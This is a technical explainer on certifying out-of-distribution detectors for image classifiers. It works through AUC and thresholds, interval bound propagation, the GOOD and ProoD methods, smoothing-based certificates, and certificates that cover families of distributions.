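# Certifying out-of-distribution detection over families of distributions

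## Out-of-distribution detectors and what it means to certify one

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not belong to the distribution behind a model's training data. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that receives a photograph of a cat. The classifier has no category for cats, so any sign it outputs is wrong, and a detector should reject the picture before it reaches the classifier. Such an input is usually called an outlier. The distribution the detector should accept is the in-distribution, and a distribution it should reject is an out-distribution.

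Researchers mostly evaluate out-of-distribution detectors by testing them on collections of outliers. These tests do not cover outliers that nobody collected, which is a concern in medical diagnosis and driving, so several groups have tried to prove precise statements about detectors instead. Most of these statements so far concern tiny changes to one image at a time. A more ambitious kind covers every probability distribution in a specified set, and is harder both to formulate and to prove.

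### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

An image classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers $f_1,\dots,f_K$, its logits, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(f_k)}{\exp(f_1)+\dots+\exp(f_K)}.$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, leaving no probability for "none of these". The largest is the classifier's confidence, which is always at least $1/K$. A traffic-sign classifier shown a cat should ideally give every class the same probability. But ordinary training uses only examples that belong to one of the classes, so nothing in it lowers the confidence on other inputs.

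*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of network becomes almost certain of its prediction when almost any input is scaled up far enough. These networks are built from the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. The logits are then $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, so for almost any $x$ the top class's lead over every other class grows linearly with $\alpha$, and the confidence approaches 1. With only two classes, a lead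 of 7 already gives a confidence of 99.9%. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same linear part $v_k$ in a region.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded, but experiments suggest that classifiers can still be overconfident within those bounds. Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of random-noise images until an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1. When they projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the classifier still had a confidence above 95% on 99.9% of them. It was somewhat less confident on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, with an average confidence of 80.0%, compared with 94.9% on its own test images.

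### From a score to a decision

That difference between 94.9% and 80.0% is what a detector exploits. It assigns each input a confidence score $s(x)$, high for inputs that look in-distribution, and compares the score with a threshold $\tau$: it accepts the input if $s(x)\ge\tau$ and rejects it otherwise. The softmax confidence is the simplest choice of score, though others exist, such as a distance to the training data inside the network. (Yoon and colleagues turn the scale round and give outliers the high scores, which changes only the sign.)

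Suppose four in-distribution images score 0.98, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.55, and four outliers score 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.30. We can grade the detector by pairing each in-distribution image with each outlier and counting how often the in-distribution image scores higher. The top three in-distribution images outscore all four outliers, and the one at 0.55 outscores only the outlier at 0.30, for a total of 13 out of 16 pairs, or about 81%. This fraction is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counting half, so chance level is 50%.

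The AUC involves no threshold, but a working detector needs one. At $\tau=0.91$, the detector in the example rejects all four outliers, for a detection rate of 100%, but it also rejects one of the four in-distribution images. An operator who needs to accept all four in-distribution images has to lower the threshold to 0.55. The detector then rejects only the outlier that scored 0.30, and the detection rate falls to 25%. If the lowest-scoring in-distribution image had scored 0.25 instead of 0.55, the AUC would still be 75%, but a threshold low enough to accept all four in-distribution images would catch no outliers.

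A full-size classifier can also have nearly the same AUC on two outlier distributions but reject them at very different rates. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, tested an ordinary classifier of nine kinds of animals on pictures of aircraft and cars. The AUCs were 92.6% and 92.7%, but with the threshold set so that 95% of animal pictures pass, the classifier rejected 51.8% of the aircraft and 24.8% of the cars. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, points out that the AUC does not depend on the threshold, while the threshold is critical in real applications.

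Papers on out-of-distribution detection often report a false positive rate, but the term has two opposite meanings. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), the positive class is the in-distribution, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepted, and the detection rate is 100% minus the false positive rate. In *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025), the positive class is the outliers, so a false positive is an in-distribution input that the detector rejected. "False positive rate at 95% true positive rate" in the first convention and "true positive rate at 5% false positive rate" in the second describe the same operating point, where the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

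### Test, attack and certificate

All the figures so far come from tests on fixed datasets of outliers. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but it covers only the images in the dataset. Yoon and colleagues point out that even a large collection of cat photographs will lack many combinations of eye colour and fur colour, and that factors like these vary continuously.

An attack searches for failures instead. It usually starts from one outlier $z$ and looks for the highest score among all images in which no pixel differs from the same pixel in $z$ by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. This set of images, defined by $\|x-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$, is called a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of $\varepsilon=0.01$, a common choice, is hardly visible.

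A certificate is a proof that no image in the ball scores above a stated value. Interval bound propagation can produce one by passing lower and upper limits for every pixel through the network layer by layer.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) illustrates testing, attack and proof with a single picture of a chimpanzee, an animal outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An ordinary classifier was overconfident on the picture. A second classifier, trained with Outlier Exposure, which penalises confidence on a large collection of unrelated images, gave it low confidence. However, an attack within radius 0.01 found a nearly identical picture on which the second classifier was also overconfident. The researchers proved that their own classifier's confidence stays below 22.7% on every picture within that radius, where the lowest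 possible value is 10%.

A failed attack is far from proof that a detector is robust. Two earlier training methods, ATOM and ACET, were reported to have near-perfect AUCs under attack. Meinke and colleagues attacked the published models again, using a better-adapted set of searches and only about a third of the original radius. They found almost no robustness in three of the four models, and for one ATOM model the AUC against house numbers fell to 8.6%. Part of the reason the earlier attacks failed is that attacks usually follow the slope of the score. Training for low confidence on outliers can make the score perfectly flat around them, so a search gets stuck even though a high score lies close by.

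### The two sides of the worst case

To grade a detector under attack, let every outlier move to the worst point of its ball before counting the pairs:

$$\text{worst-case AUC}=\Pr\Big(s(x)>\max_{\|z'-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}s(z')\Big),$$

where $x$ is a random in-distribution input and $z$ a random outlier. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, but it is possible to trap it. An attack produces an actual image with an actual score, and the true maximum is at least that high. A certificate gives a ceiling, and the true maximum is at most that high. Continuing the example, with invented numbers:

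| Outlier | Original score | Highest score an attack found | Proved ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pairs won by in-distribution images | 13 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Counting with the attack's scores gives the adversarial AUC (AAUC), here 75%. This may be too high, since a better attack could raise some outlier's score enough to misrank another pair. Counting with the ceilings gives the guaranteed AUC (GAUC), here 50%, which may be too low because some outlier may never reach its ceiling. The true worst-case AUC therefore lies between the GAUC and the AAUC.

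A bound is sound if the true value can never lie on the wrong side of it. A certificate must be sound, but a sound bound can still be too loose, or far from the true value, to be useful. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, certified a small network for handwritten digits, with letters as the outliers and $\varepsilon=0.05$. A standard method gave a GAUC of 18.9% and their own method gave 36.1% for the same network and letters, so the increase came from a tighter proof rather than a better detector. Their attack left the AUC at 88.8%, and the wide gap between 36.1% and 88.8% could come from a loose proof, a weak attack or both.

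A bound is vacuous if it is true but so weak that it would hold for any detector. The standard case is a GAUC of 0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained this value for Certified Certain Uncertainty, an earlier method whose guarantees use a different measure of distance. Converting those guarantees to a per-pixel limit raised the upper bounds on confidence so much that, even for pure noise, they exceeded the highest confidence on any in-distribution test image. Yet no attack brought the AUC on the same noise below 100%. Researchers also enter a GAUC of 0% for every detector that has no certificate, so the value reflects what has been proved about a detector and does not necessarily mean the detector performs poorly.

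A detector that gives every input the same score is useless, but it still has an AUC of 50% because every pair is tied. Its GAUC is also 50%, since no attack can change its score. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore defined a conservative AUC that counts ties as zero, so this detector's conservative AUC is zero.

### Every input nearby, or every distribution in a family

The certificates described so far are point-wise. For one given outlier $z$ they establish a claim of the form "for every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of this outlier, the score is below the threshold":

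$$\text{for all }x\text{ with }\|x-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon:\quad s(x)<\tau.$$

One might hope to drop the ball and prove the same for every possible outlier. Meinke and colleagues considered grading a detector by the single worst sample of the whole out-distribution and dismissed the idea, because one high-scoring outlier would bring the result close to zero. A claim about distributions avoids this by allowing averages. It has the form "for every distribution in this family, the average score is below the threshold":

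$$\text{for all }p\in\mathcal P:\quad \mathbb E_{x\sim p}[s(x)]<\tau.$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the distribution family, a set of probability distributions over inputs, and $\mathbb E_{x\sim p}$ is the average over inputs drawn from $p$. Such a claim can also be about properties other than the average score. For example, Berrada and colleagues bound the average probability of each class, within a more general formal specification.

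Sensor noise gives a simple example of a family. A camera photographs an outlier $z$, and its electronics add a random error to each pixel. The engineer does not know the distribution of the error, but is sure that it never exceeds 0.04 in either direction and that it averages zero. The family consists of every distribution that meets these two conditions. Under one member, the error is $+0.04$ or $-0.04$ with equal probability. Under another, it is $+0.04$ one time in five and $-0.01$ otherwise. A steady error of $+0.04$ on every pixel is not in the family, because its average is not zero, but the point-wise claim with $\varepsilon=0.04$ still has to cover it.

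An artificially simple score that adds up 1,000 pixels, each with weight 0.01, shows how much this matters. An error of $+0.04$ in every pixel raises the score by $1000\times0.01\times0.04=0.4$. If an outlier starts at 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, this error pushes its score to 0.7, so the point-wise claim is false. The claim about the family is true, because zero-mean noise leaves the average score at 0.3 whatever the noise's distribution. Real networks are not linear, and noise can shift their average score, so the claim about the family needs its own proof.

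As Berrada and colleagues note, the point-wise claim is the special case of the distributional claim in which each distribution in the family puts all its probability on one image in the ball. The point-wise claim also implies the distributional claim for noise within the same limits, since an average of scores below $\tau$ is itself below $\tau$. For such noise, the distributional claim is weaker because it limits only the average score, and it can hold where the point-wise claim fails. For example, if a ten-class classifier has an average confidence of at most 0.2, up to one in seven noisy images could still reach 0.8, with the rest at the minimum of 0.1.

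The main attraction of the distributional form is that $\mathcal P$ can be any set of distributions we can write down, including one that extends beyond a small ball. Some families are harder to specify than others: noise with fixed limits takes two short conditions, while a family that leads from one photograph of a cat to photographs of other cats takes much more.

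## What point-wise certificates prove and where they stop

A point-wise certificate requires only an outlier, a radius and the network itself, with no description of what other outliers might look like. Proving the ceiling is the difficult part, because the ball around even a small photograph contains far more images than a computer could check one by one. Two well-known certified detectors, GOOD and ProoD, obtain the ceiling with interval bound propagation (IBP), which works much like an ordinary run of the network.

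### Interval bound propagation by hand

IBP replaces the value of every unit in the network with two numbers, a lower and an upper limit. Each pixel starts with the limits $x-\varepsilon$ and $x+\varepsilon$. A unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and that sum is largest when every input with a positive weight sits at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight sits at its lower limit. For the smallest sum, the choice is reversed. If $W_+$ contains the positive weights of a layer, $W_-$ the negative ones, $b$ the constants the layer adds and $\sigma$ the ReLU function, the limits for layer $l$ are

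$$\overline{x}^{(l)}=\sigma\big(W_+\overline{x}^{(l-1)}+W_-\underline{x}^{(l-1)}+b\big),\qquad \underline{x}^{(l)}=\sigma\big(W_+\underline{x}^{(l-1)}+W_-\overline{x}^{(l-1)}+b\big).$$

ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so applying it to a valid bound on its input gives a valid bound on its output. The output layer uses the same rule without the ReLU.

Take a network with two inputs, the hidden units $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, and the output $h_1+h_2$. At the input $(0.5,0.5)$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limits are:

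| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $x_1-x_2$ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| $x_1+x_2-1$ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Output $h_1+h_2$ | 0 | 0.4 |

IBP therefore proves that the output never exceeds 0.4, but the true maximum is 0.2. When both hidden units are above zero, their sum is $2x_1-1$, which is at most 0.2. When only one is above zero, it is also at most 0.2. The IBP bound is twice the true maximum because $h_1$ reaches 0.2 only at $x_2=0.4$ and $h_2$ only at $x_2=0.6$, but IBP lets $x_2$ take a different value for each unit.

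This kind of error tends to grow with every layer, so the bounds are often useless for deep networks that weren't trained with them in mind. Tighter methods exist but are harder to apply to large networks. The usual remedy is to include the IBP bound in the training objective. Training then favours weights that keep the bound low, and for networks trained this way the bound is often close to the true value.

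### GOOD: a classifier trained on its own bound

Bitterwolf and colleagues used this approach in GOOD, short for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection. A classifier's confidence depends only on the differences between its logits, so they used IBP to compute an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on every difference $f_k-f_l$ over the ball. The confidence anywhere in the ball is then at most

$$\max_k\frac{1}{\sum_l \exp(-u_{kl})}.$$

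In a ten-class problem where no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5, softmax confidence is at most 15.5%. If that limit is 5, confidence is at most 94.3%.

During training, GOOD penalises classification errors on in-distribution images and, for outliers, the largest $u_{kl}$, written here as $u$. Early in training, $u$ can be orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, so the outlier penalty is $\log(u^2/2+1)$, which grows slowly for large $u$ and behaves like $u^2/2$ for small $u$. The researchers also increased the radius gradually. As training outliers, they used 50 million images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of everyday photographs.

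The method worked best for a classifier of house numbers. At a radius of 0.03, it had an accuracy of 96.3% and a GAUC of at least 97.3% on all four outlier datasets in the main comparison. CIFAR-10 was harder because the training outliers still included pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If a picture of a dog counts as an outlier, forcing down the confidence around it also lowers the confidence on in-distribution dogs. When the researchers applied the worst-case penalty to every training outlier, the GAUC against CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes, was 54.2%. The ordinary AUC was 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for a normally trained classifier. Applying the penalty only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest bounds in each batch raised the ordinary AUC to 85.6% but reduced the GAUC to 42.3%.

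GOOD also restricts the classifier to an architecture that IBP can handle. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 90%, compared with 95% for a standard deeper network. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, they obtained only models with accuracy below 25%.

### ProoD: leaving the proof to a small discriminator

Meinke and colleagues got around this in ProoD by separating the proof from the classification. An ordinary classifier of any size estimates $p(y\mid x,i)$, the probability of class $y$ if the input $x$ is in-distribution. A second network with only five layers, the discriminator, estimates $p(i\mid x)$, the probability that $x$ is in-distribution in the first place. ProoD combines them in a mixture:

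$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,i)\,p(i\mid x)+\frac1K\big(1-p(i\mid x)\big).$$

The second term gives each of the $K$ classes the same probability if the input is an outlier. Since $p(y\mid x,i)$ can never exceed 1, even an attack that fools the classifier completely cannot raise the confidence above

$$\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}p(i\mid x').$$

Only the discriminator needs a proof, and it has a single output to bound.

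The small network above can serve as a discriminator if we subtract 2 from its output and apply the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-g})$, which turns any number $g$ into a probability. The IBP limit of 0.4 becomes −1.6, which the logistic function maps to 0.168. With ten classes, the confidence bound is $0.1+0.9\times0.168$, or about 0.25. The true maximum of 0.2 would give about 0.23, so in this example an IBP limit twice the true maximum raises the confidence bound by only about two percentage points.

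If $g$ is the discriminator's output before the logistic function and $\overline g(z)$ is the IBP upper limit on $g$ over the ball around $z$, the training loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{r=1}^{N}\log\big(1+e^{-g(x_r)}\big)+\frac1M\sum_{s=1}^{M}\log\big(1+e^{\overline g(z_s)}\big),$$

for $N$ in-distribution images $x_r$ and $M$ outliers $z_s$. The loss is one-sided, because it uses the worst case around outliers but only the original in-distribution images. Meinke and colleagues argue that a slightly altered in-distribution image may still be normal, for example if the change resembles camera noise, or may be so unusual that a detector should reject it. Robustness around in-distribution images also tends to reduce accuracy. The price is that ProoD offers no protection against an attacker who wants legitimate images rejected.

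This loss gives in-distribution images and worst-case outliers equal weight, so $p(i\mid x)$ tends to be low. The researchers therefore added a constant to $g$ before training the classifier. For CIFAR-10 they chose 3, which amounts to assuming that in-distribution images are about 20 times as common as outliers, since $e^3\approx20$. A larger constant improves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee. They then kept the discriminator fixed and used Outlier Exposure to train the classifier inside the mixture.

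The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the outliers and $\varepsilon=0.01$. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | GAUC | AAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 94.91 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Discriminator alone | – | 72.6 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| ProoD | 94.99 | 98.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 |

ProoD matches the uncertified classifier on accuracy and ordinary detection. Its worst-case AUC on these images lies between 53.3%, the lower bound given by the proof (the GAUC), and 54.1%, the upper bound given by the attack. The gap between these bounds was at most 1.4 points on every outlier dataset in the main comparison. The GAUC is therefore low because the detector is weak in the worst case, and a better proof technique could raise it very little.

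The guarantees varied with the task. A CIFAR-100 classifier had an AUC of 91.5% against house numbers but a GAUC of only 19.7%. A classifier for larger pictures of nine kinds of animals had an accuracy of 97.25% and a GAUC of 57.5% against flowers, 65.7% against cars and 67.4% against aircraft.

These figures look worse once the detector has a threshold. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, ProoD rejects 90.9% of unmodified house numbers, but the attack within radius 0.01 reduces that to zero. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method of the time, including their own, could give useful bounds on the adversarial false positive rate. In their results, the discriminator alone is a partial exception, with a guaranteed detection rate of 15.1% on house numbers, but it rejects only 23.1% of them without any attack and cannot classify images.

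ProoD also has a guarantee for inputs far from the data, where Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary ReLU networks become overconfident. ProoD avoids this by allowing only negative weights in the discriminator's output layer. The units of the last hidden layer cannot go below zero, so as the input grows, each must eventually stay constant or increase. If any unit keeps increasing, the negative weights drive $g$ towards minus infinity, $p(i\mid x)$ approaches 0 and the confidence approaches $1/K$.

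The earlier small network lacks this guarantee because its output weights are positive. As the input $(1,1)$ is scaled up, $h_2$ grows without limit and $p(i\mid x)$ approaches 1. With output weights of −1, $p(i\mid x)$ would approach 0. Even with those weights, scaling up $(-1,-1)$ would leave both hidden units at zero and $p(i\mid x)$ at 0.12, but the theorem excludes such directions. Meinke and colleagues searched for them in a real discriminator, but $p(i\mid x)$ fell to zero along all 100 directions their search produced. Like the theorem by Hein and colleagues, the guarantee has little direct bearing on ordinary images.

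### Smoothing and Euclidean balls

Another technique gives certificates for networks that are too deep for IBP, but over a ball of a different shape, the $\ell_2$ ball. This ball limits the Euclidean distance between two images (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), so a few pixels can change a lot as long as the others barely move. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) derives a confidence bound over $\ell_2$ balls for any classifier.

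They start from randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier $F$ with its average output under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$G(x)=\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}[F(x+\delta)].$$

The averaging limits the slope of every class probability in $G$ to $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about $0.8/\sigma$, however abruptly $F$ changes. With $\sigma=0.12$, moving an image by a distance of 0.03 can raise a class probability by at most 0.2.

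Franco and colleagues turn this into a certificate for any input whose highest class probability $p$ under $G$ is above one half. Within a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, no class probability exceeds $p+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For $p=0.6$ and $\sigma=0.12$, the distance is 0.03 and the ceiling is 0.80. For $p$ above about 0.66, the ceiling is greater than 1 and therefore vacuous. For $p$ of one half or less, the formula gives no positive distance, so the theorem provides no certificate for an outlier with low confidence, even though a good detector should give outliers low confidence. The slope limit would still apply to such an outlier at a fixed radius.

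The certificate holds for the smoothed classifier $G$, not for $F$. Computing $G$ exactly is impractical, so the researchers estimated it from 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a failure probability of 0.1%.

The complete system, DISTRO, adds a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images. It performs one denoising step before the classifier sees the image, and ProoD's discriminator runs alongside. This raised certified accuracy on in-distribution CIFAR-10 images to 82.77% at $\sigma=0.12$, compared with 33.92% for ProoD.

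For out-of-distribution detection, Franco and colleagues reported an average $\ell_2$ GAUC of 88.97% for DISTRO and 52.36% for ProoD. Neither number is comparable with ProoD's 53.3% for house numbers. The $\ell_2$ figures count a certificate with any radius above zero. Covering the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.01 around a CIFAR image would take a Euclidean radius of about 0.55. The calculation also assigns a score of zero to every input without a certificate. Zero is the best possible score for an outlier, and the proof does not rule out a higher score nearby, so the result is not a lower bound on the worst-case AUC. Under the $\ell_\infty$ measure with $\varepsilon=0.01$, DISTRO and ProoD had almost identical averages, 59.53% and 59.56%.

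Another comparison in the same paper lists ATOM, an adversarial training method, with a guaranteed $\ell_\infty$ AUC of 97.63% but an AUC under attack of only 62.79% at the same radius. At least one of these values must be wrong, because a valid guaranteed AUC cannot exceed the AUC under attack.

*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) also applied smoothing but evaluated it at a fixed radius. On one set of product images, it reports that no change within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.2 can lower the AUC below 98.2%. Detecting defects in one type of product is a much narrower task than rejecting every image outside ten classes.

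### Where these figures stand in 2026

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) found limited work on provable guarantees for robust out-of-distribution detection and no standard way to evaluate robust detectors. Several papers from 2026 address related problems, but none of those discussed here reports a higher GAUC for ProoD's setting.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tests detectors for CIFAR-10 under attack. Its method, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of an input and takes the median. If the median is high enough, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the scores vary less, on the theory that outliers have less stable scores. At a radius of 8/255, the attack reduced the average AUC over six outlier datasets to 3.76% for plain softmax confidence and 58.81% for the best version of ROSS.

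This is an AAUC, so a stronger attack could lower it. In the main experiments, the attack used the gradient of the underlying score, not that of the final ROSS score. At the same radius, ProoD has a lower but proved GAUC of 39.2% on one particularly difficult outlier dataset, CIFAR-100, and no attack within that radius can push the AUC below it.

Other certificates cover different properties. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) guarantees that a classifier refuses every adversarial input within an $\ell_2$ limit, though the classifier also refuses some clean inputs. The guarantee does not cover unaltered images, such as an ordinary photograph of a cat. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) certifies anomaly detection under dynamic time warping, a distance that allows parts of a signal to be stretched or delayed.

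*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that a detector's certificates can remain valid while it stops detecting outliers. It studies detectors that keep adapting to unlabelled inputs during use, and it certifies limits on contamination and on the false positive rate. An attack moved the outliers step by step towards in-distribution data. The certificates held at every step, but they did not bound the true positive rate, which fell from 0.615 to 0.004.

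### Too narrow for some uses, too strict for others

The main weakness of point-wise certificates is that each one covers only a small ball around one outlier. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and a ball of radius 0.01 fills at most $0.02^{3072}$ of the space of all such images. With 50 million balls, one for every training outlier of GOOD, the certificates would still cover less than one part in $10^{5211}$. Most of that space is noise, so this fraction somewhat overstates the problem. But two photographs of cats will almost always differ by more than 0.01 in some pixel, so a certificate for one does not cover the other.

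The balls also leave out many harmless changes to a photograph. Moving a picture of black bars on white by one pixel changes the values along the edges by up to 1, a hundred times the radius. Brightening a picture by 0.05 also takes it outside the ball, as do most changes of colour. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that certificates based on such distances are unlikely to cover rotations and translations. This is a practical problem for GOOD, since Yoon and colleagues found that its detection deteriorates under affine changes, which include rotations and translations.

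Evidence from ordinary classifiers also suggests that robustness within a ball does not reliably carry over to other changes. *CTBENCH* (2024) tested models on corrupted images of handwritten digits and found that certified training generally preserved accuracy better than standard training, but not when the corruption was a change in brightness. The models with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the most accurate on corrupted images.

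Cullen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a certificate shows a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. They give the example of a classifier that predicts the same class for every input with a fixed score of 0.75. Every prediction is certified, but most are wrong. Similarly, when a detector is in use, a low ceiling on confidence around an incoming image proves that the detector would also reject all the image's close neighbours, but the image may still be in-distribution. The figures for GOOD and ProoD avoid this problem only because the researchers knew which test images were outliers.

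For random noise, however, requiring a detector to withstand every perturbation in a ball is too strict. In the earlier sensor-noise example, the point-wise claim failed because all 1,000 pixels could rise by 0.04 at once. Suppose instead that each pixel's error is $+0.04$ or $-0.04$ with equal probability, independently of the others. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent, bounded errors strays far from its average, the chance that the score reaches the threshold is below $10^{-54}$. The point-wise certificate still fails, because the ball contains every harmful combination of errors, however improbable. An engineer who relied on it would discard a detector that works well with this camera. ProoD's guaranteed detection rate of zero likewise does not show how many outliers it would catch under ordinary sensor noise.

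Changing the radius cannot solve both problems. A smaller ball excludes some realistic noise, while a larger one gives a hypothetical adversary more freedom long before it includes other photographs of cats. Eventually it also includes images that the detector should accept. For example, a ball of radius 0.5 around a uniformly grey picture contains every possible image, including every traffic sign.

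### What the transfer to new outliers shows

Point-wise certificates still have advantages. A ball takes one line to define, and anyone can check whether an image belongs to it. A family that relies on a generative model may omit important outliers or include in-distribution images by mistake. A ball with a small radius avoids the second risk, because an invisible change does not turn an outlier, such as a cat, into an in-distribution image, such as a traffic sign. The ball is also the right specification for an attacker who can make only small changes to an image file, since such an attacker would choose the worst combination of pixels.

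The guarantees also extend beyond the training outliers. Meinke and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 version of ProoD with pictures from OpenImages, a collection of varied photographs. Its GAUC was 47.7% on other pictures from that collection and 53.3% on house numbers, which it had not seen in training. At a radius about three times as large as in training, the GAUC against CIFAR-100 was still 39.2%, down from 46.1%.

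This is good evidence that training does more than lower the ceilings around the outliers it uses, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. The same ProoD model had a GAUC of 82.2% on cropped pictures of scenes and 35.0% on uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a digit classifier without using any letters, and it separated digits from unmodified letters with an AUC of 99.0%. Its GAUC at a radius of 0.3 was 99.4% against grey-scale photographs and 78.0% against pictures of clothing, but only 3.3% against letters, the outliers that most resemble digits.

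The transfer itself is not a proof either. The researchers needed each test image to compute its ceiling. They proved a separate statement about each ball and averaged the results, but they have no theorem about the ceilings for unseen images. Statistics can fill part of this gap. With 1,000 randomly chosen house numbers, as in the ProoD experiments, Hoeffding's inequality puts the GAUC for the whole distribution of house numbers within about 4 percentage points of the measured value, with 95% confidence and for a fixed set of in-distribution images. This bound does not apply to other distributions, such as X-rays or photographs of cats.

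## Choosing the family and the property to certify

To cover X-rays or photographs of cats as well as house numbers, a claim has to describe a set of distributions that includes them. Berrada and colleagues give a general form for such claims:

$$\text{for all }p\in\mathcal P:\quad \psi(\phi(p))\le 0.$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the distribution family. The network $\phi$ maps each input to logits, and $\phi(p)$ is the distribution of those logits when the inputs come from $p$. If the network draws its weights at random for every prediction, $\phi(p)$ includes that randomness too. The function $\psi$ maps $\phi(p)$ to a number that is zero or less exactly when the network behaves as required.

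For out-of-distribution detection, Berrada and colleagues use one condition per class $i$:

$$\psi(\phi(p))=\mathbb E_{y\sim\phi(p)}[\mathrm{softmax}(y)_i]-p_{\max}.$$

If the limit $p_{\max}$ is 0.20 and class $i$ has an average probability of 0.15, then $\psi=-0.05$ and the condition holds. Proving the condition for the whole family requires an upper bound on $\psi$ that covers every distribution in it. A bound of $-0.01$ is enough, but a bound of $+0.03$ is inconclusive because it may be loose.

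The same form can express properties that compare two distributions. For example, one might require a classifier to be less certain on average when sensor noise is stronger. Each member of the family is then a pair of noise distributions, and $\psi$ compares the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the predictions under the two distributions.

A detector that gives every input the same low score can meet the condition on outliers, so the specification also needs a requirement for in-distribution inputs, such as a minimum share the detector must accept.

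### Ways to describe a family

The table compares five ways to define $\mathcal P$.

| Family | Needed beforehand | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Point masses in a ball | An outlier and a radius | Larger changes, and any allowance for how improbable a change is |
| Noise with limits on its range, mean and tails | An outlier and reliable limits on the noise | Noise that breaks the limits, and new subjects |
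| All distributions within a distance of a reference | A sample of outliers, a distance and a radius | Outliers unlike the sample |
| Known transformations | A formula and a range for its parameters | Changes that have no formula |
| A generator's outputs | A trained generator and a set of latent codes | Images the generator cannot produce |

Noise families need care because their conditions interact. Berrada and colleagues require every pixel's error $\omega$ to stay within $\pm\varepsilon$ and to satisfy

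$$\mathbb E[e^{t\omega}]\le e^{\sigma^2t^2/2}\quad\text{for every number }t.$$

This sub-Gaussian condition forces the average error to be zero and limits large errors roughly as in Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The paper's experiment sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.04 and $\sigma$ to 0.1. By Hoeffding's lemma, any error that averages zero and stays within $\pm0.04$ meets the condition with $\sigma=0.04$, so at $\sigma=0.1$ the condition excludes only errors with a non-zero average. Conditions can also exclude more than they seem to. The same paper's worked example uses the family of distributions on $[-1,1]$ with mean 0 and variance 1, but only one distribution meets all three conditions, an even coin flip between $-1$ and $1$.

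Berrada and colleagues' bound for noise also assumes that pixel errors are independent and follow the same distribution. A flickering lamp brightens all pixels together, so their errors are not independent, even if each one stays within the limits.

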